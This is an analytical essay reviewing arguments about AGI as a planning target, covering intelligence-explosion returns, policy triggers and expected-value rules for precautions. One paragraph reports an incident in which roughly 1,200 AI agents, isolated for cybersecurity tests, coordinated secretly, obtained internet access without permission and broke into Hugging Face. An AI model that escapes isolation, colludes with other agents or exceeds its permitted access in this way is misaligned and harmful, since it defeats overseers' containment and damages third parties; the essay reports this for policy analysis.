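Some critics of planning around AGI propose setting more specific goals, pursuing many goals by different methods, and letting more people help choose them. For example, funders could spread computing power across several lines of research instead of putting most of it into AGI.

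OpenAI's definitions of AGI illustrate the illusion of consensus. Its charter defined AGI by the work it could do, while its reported agreement with Microsoft defined it by $100 billion in profits. But specific goals don't prevent every trap. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the pursuit of top benchmark scores as an example of the goal lottery, even though a benchmark score is a very specific goal.

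They also consider the reply that researchers should define AGI better instead of dropping it. They grant that Morris and colleagues' levels avoid some of the traps, but they think a single unifying vision conflicts with having many specific goals, and that the word encourages hype however carefully anyone defines it. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This aim is worthy but even vaguer than AGI, and OpenAI already claims a very similar mission.

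### A milestone without sudden effects

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be unmistakable or its effects to be immediate.

Their main argument is that a technology changes the economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to adapt laws. With electricity, computing and the internet, this took decades. They also expect the country that uses AI best to gain more than the one that reaches AGI first, because knowledge of how to build AI spreads within months. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding takes a similar view in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. He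 says he has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away, and that the predicted date keeps moving back.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. A system might be capable of running a medical experiment, but people decide whether to let it run one on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to change their plans. The muted reaction to Brockman's announcement in September 2026 is consistent with that conclusion. Under Microsoft's earlier contracts, an announcement could have had large consequences, but only because the companies had agreed to them.

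The argument from slow adoption works better for jobs than for security, because a dangerous system can do harm before most people use it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not chosen to give them that power. Still, nobody had to decide whether the agents were AGI before responding to the incident, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point.

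They allow one possible exception, which is that progress might speed up abruptly if AI systems could keep improving their own successors. They want early warning systems for that, but they don't think a definition of AGI would provide the warning, because AGI and self-improvement could each exist without the other.

### Speed of learning as the target

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object to the word "general". They argue that people are good at what evolution made important to them and bad at most other things. For example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is brilliant compared with other people but much weaker than programs that are fairly easy to write.

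Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. That is true, but hardly anyone will ever want most of those problems solved, so it is a weak reason to deny that people are general in the ordinary sense.

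As an alternative to AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to beat people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They expect specialised systems to do best, because a system with limited resources gains from concentrating on fewer tasks, so they would use separate systems for predicting protein structures and folding laundry.

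Speed of learning would be useful to planners, since a system that can learn a new job in a day threatens jobs beyond those it can already do. But to measure it, someone has to choose the tasks and decide how to combine the results. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in 1 hour and welding in 100, while another takes 10 hours for each. The second is about five times as fast by the arithmetic mean of the times, but the two are equal by the geometric mean. Goldfeder and colleagues also admit that they haven't defined "utility", which decides which tasks outside the human range count. Their target therefore only partly meets their own requirement that a goal be measurable. It also points towards self-supervised learning and world models, the approach that one of them, Yann LeCun, has promoted for years.

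### In defence of a vague goal

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term AGI used to be useful but is now misleading. She describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related meanings. When every AI system was narrow, people could use the term loosely and still understand one another. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. She would instead name the change one expects, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Togelius (2025) is harsher in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*. A central argument of his book *Artificial General Intelligence* is that AGI is undefinable and unlikely ever to be a useful concept.

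Defenders of AGI as a goal can reply that shared goals help people coordinate. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. Chipmakers used it as a timetable for investment, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede in a footnote that strong agreement on a goal can be crucial, as with climate change. However, engineers can count the components on a chip and climate scientists can measure temperature, whereas companies that share the goal of AGI can coordinate their spending without agreeing on what they are trying to build.

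Another defence is that a term can be too loose for science but clear enough for economics. The blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) compares AGI with the word processor. Many machines process words, including typewriters, but people know what a word processor is and how much it changed office work. The comparison is fair, but people learned what word processors were by using them, and a planner has to recognise AGI before using it.

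A broad concept can also cover dangers that nobody has listed. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for how governments should prepare for transformative AI, assumes that there is a real possibility of such AI within ten years and that its capabilities are deeply uncertain. If both assumptions are right, a plan that covers only known dangers will have gaps. For example, a government with one team for AI-assisted fraud and another for AI-assisted hacking might have nobody responsible for AI agents that secretly cooperate. This is a good reason to include a broad scenario in a plan, but the scenario doesn't have to be called AGI.

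### If AI automates AI research

The best case for planning around a threshold comes from Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They consider an "intelligence explosion", in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Better AI systems would do more research, do it faster, and so produce still better systems.

Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total research ever done lets the same computers run 2^r times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

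2 ÷ 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though they call the data limited. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But tasks that are hard to automate, or training runs that take months, might slow it. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the available data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion.

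This is a serious reason to watch for the point at which AI systems automate AI research. A system could reach that point without being AGI, so a planner who waited for AGI might notice too late.

### Planning without a trusted date

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios instead of picking the most likely year. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. In the same way, a government could prepare for several AI futures, choosing ones that are plausible, would matter a great deal and have had too little attention. They would start different kinds of policy at different times:

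| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a system shows a dangerous capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it |
| Research, talent and infrastructure | Continuously | These take years to build up, and stopping and restarting is costly |
| Help for workers | When jobs or wages change, with the system for delivering it already in place | New benefits and training programmes take years of legislation and administration |

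If AGI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe, and everyone will see what went wrong. Preparing too early also has drawbacks, but they are harder to see. Regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions it discouraged. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use the danger of being late to justify almost any spending, so they favour investments that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems.

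Language models drafted much of the report's text, so readers should check its claims against the sources. At least one claim is wrong, because the report repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from amateurs', which rested on a spreadsheet error that Grace reported in 2016. The report also came out before the latest survey of AI researchers. Its planning advice doesn't depend on that finding or on the survey.

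### Choosing triggers

A plan without a date needs triggers, which are events chosen in advance that would lead people to revise it. Sarma and colleagues, for example, say that plans that assume AGI is far away would need revision if AI systems completed multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

It is unclear whether AI research has already passed the 50% mark. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimates on a six-level scale. AI at least "collaborates" in over 90% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it does large parts of the work under close human direction. AI "leads" in only 26% of that research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. OpenAI instead measures time, and its agents work 5.7 workdays for every human workday, or 85%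 of the total. The trigger has been met at Anthropic if collaboration counts as substantial automation, but not if AI has to lead. The trigger also doesn't specify whether one company is enough.

The software trigger does not specify a success rate. If "multiweek" means at least 80 hours of skilled work, and METR's time horizon doubles every four months from its February 2026 values, AI would reach the trigger in about January 2027 at 50% success and March 2028 at 80%. Both dates depend on extrapolating well beyond what METR could measure reliably at the time.

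An alternative is to look for a change in the rate of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes choosing a measure of AI progress, establishing its past trend, and testing whether a new model breaks the trend. If a government had set the threshold at 1.5 times the earlier pace, METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast would have met it. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year, compared with Epoch's 14, would not have. This method avoids arguments about what counts as automation, but a measured acceleration can have other causes, such as a company catching up with its rivals.

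Governments also need to know when the trigger has been met. Pistillo and colleagues point out that companies now disclose these figures voluntarily, irregularly and by their own measures. They want the US government to set a common reporting standard, and Chan and colleagues suggest reporting to both governments and outside auditors. Without such reporting, the company that would face new restrictions also decides whether anyone else learns that the trigger has been met.

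Sarma and colleagues are inconsistent about how binding a trigger should be. They recommend explicit triggers in their summary, but in a later chapter they warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response, because AI has passed many remarkable thresholds without much change in policy. A reasonable compromise is to make the review automatic but not its result. For example, a law could require officials to meet within 30 days of the trigger and choose among plans they had already written. Chan and colleagues likewise want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears, because normal policymaking would be too slow.

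### How large a loss justifies a precaution

The earlier example of a precaution that costs 1 unit follows a general rule. If p is the probability that AGI arrives within a certain period, and the precaution would then avert a loss of L units, it is worth taking when

p × L > 1

L must exceed 20 if p is 5%, and about 3.3 if p is 30%. Both values of p are realistic for the next 20 years. Davidson's outside view gives about 5%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implies roughly a third, though the two define AGI differently.

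| Loss averted | Expected benefit at 5% | Expected benefit at 30% | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Not at either probability |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3 | Only at 30% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 15 | At both |

The disagreement about probability therefore matters only for precautions that would avert a loss of between 3.3 and 20 times their cost. A government might put a new unemployment scheme in this range, and testing whether AI models can help someone build biological weapons well above it. The estimate of L may matter more than the forecast, because raising the probability from 5% to 30% multiplies the expected benefit by six, while two experts could easily disagree about the size of the loss by a factor of ten.

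Some precautions are useful even without AGI. If one brings a benefit of 0.8 units regardless, AGI has to justify only the remaining 0.2. L then needs to exceed only 4 at a probability of 5%, or 0.7 at 30%. This is why Sarma and colleagues prefer investments that are useful in every scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor show a similar preference in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which sets out the downsides of extraordinary measures and discusses ways to make society more resilient without them.

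### Where the rule fails

The rule fails when L is enormous. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of a million units, a one-in-10,000 chance of it would justify spending 100 units, but no one can tell a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity are too unreliable to inform policy.

It also assumes every choice must be made now or never, which is a mistake for precautions that cannot be undone. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving, and a precaution that costs 1 unit would avert a loss of 10 if it does. Acting now has an expected net benefit of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 units. If a government could wait for clear evidence and still act in time, it would pay only when AGI was coming, and the expected net benefit would be 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 2.7 units. Waiting is better unless the chance that the evidence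 would come too late is above about 26%.

At a 5% chance of AGI, acting now loses half a unit on average, while waiting for evidence gains 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 units. Whether to take the precaution now therefore depends on the forecast, but a cheap monitoring system is worth having at either probability. The evidence will rarely be as clear as this calculation assumes, so the values given for waiting are upper limits.

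The rule leaves out the effect of false alarms, which make people stop listening. Suppose each public warning causes a loss of 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 30 if everyone acted on it. At a 5% chance of AGI, the first warning prevents an expected loss of 1.5 units. If every false alarm makes a tenth of the remaining listeners stop paying attention, the fifth warning prevents an expected loss of only 0.98 units, less than the loss it causes. At a 30% chance, a warning would still prevent more loss than it causes after 20 false alarms, although 20 in a row would be strong evidence that the chance had never been 30%.
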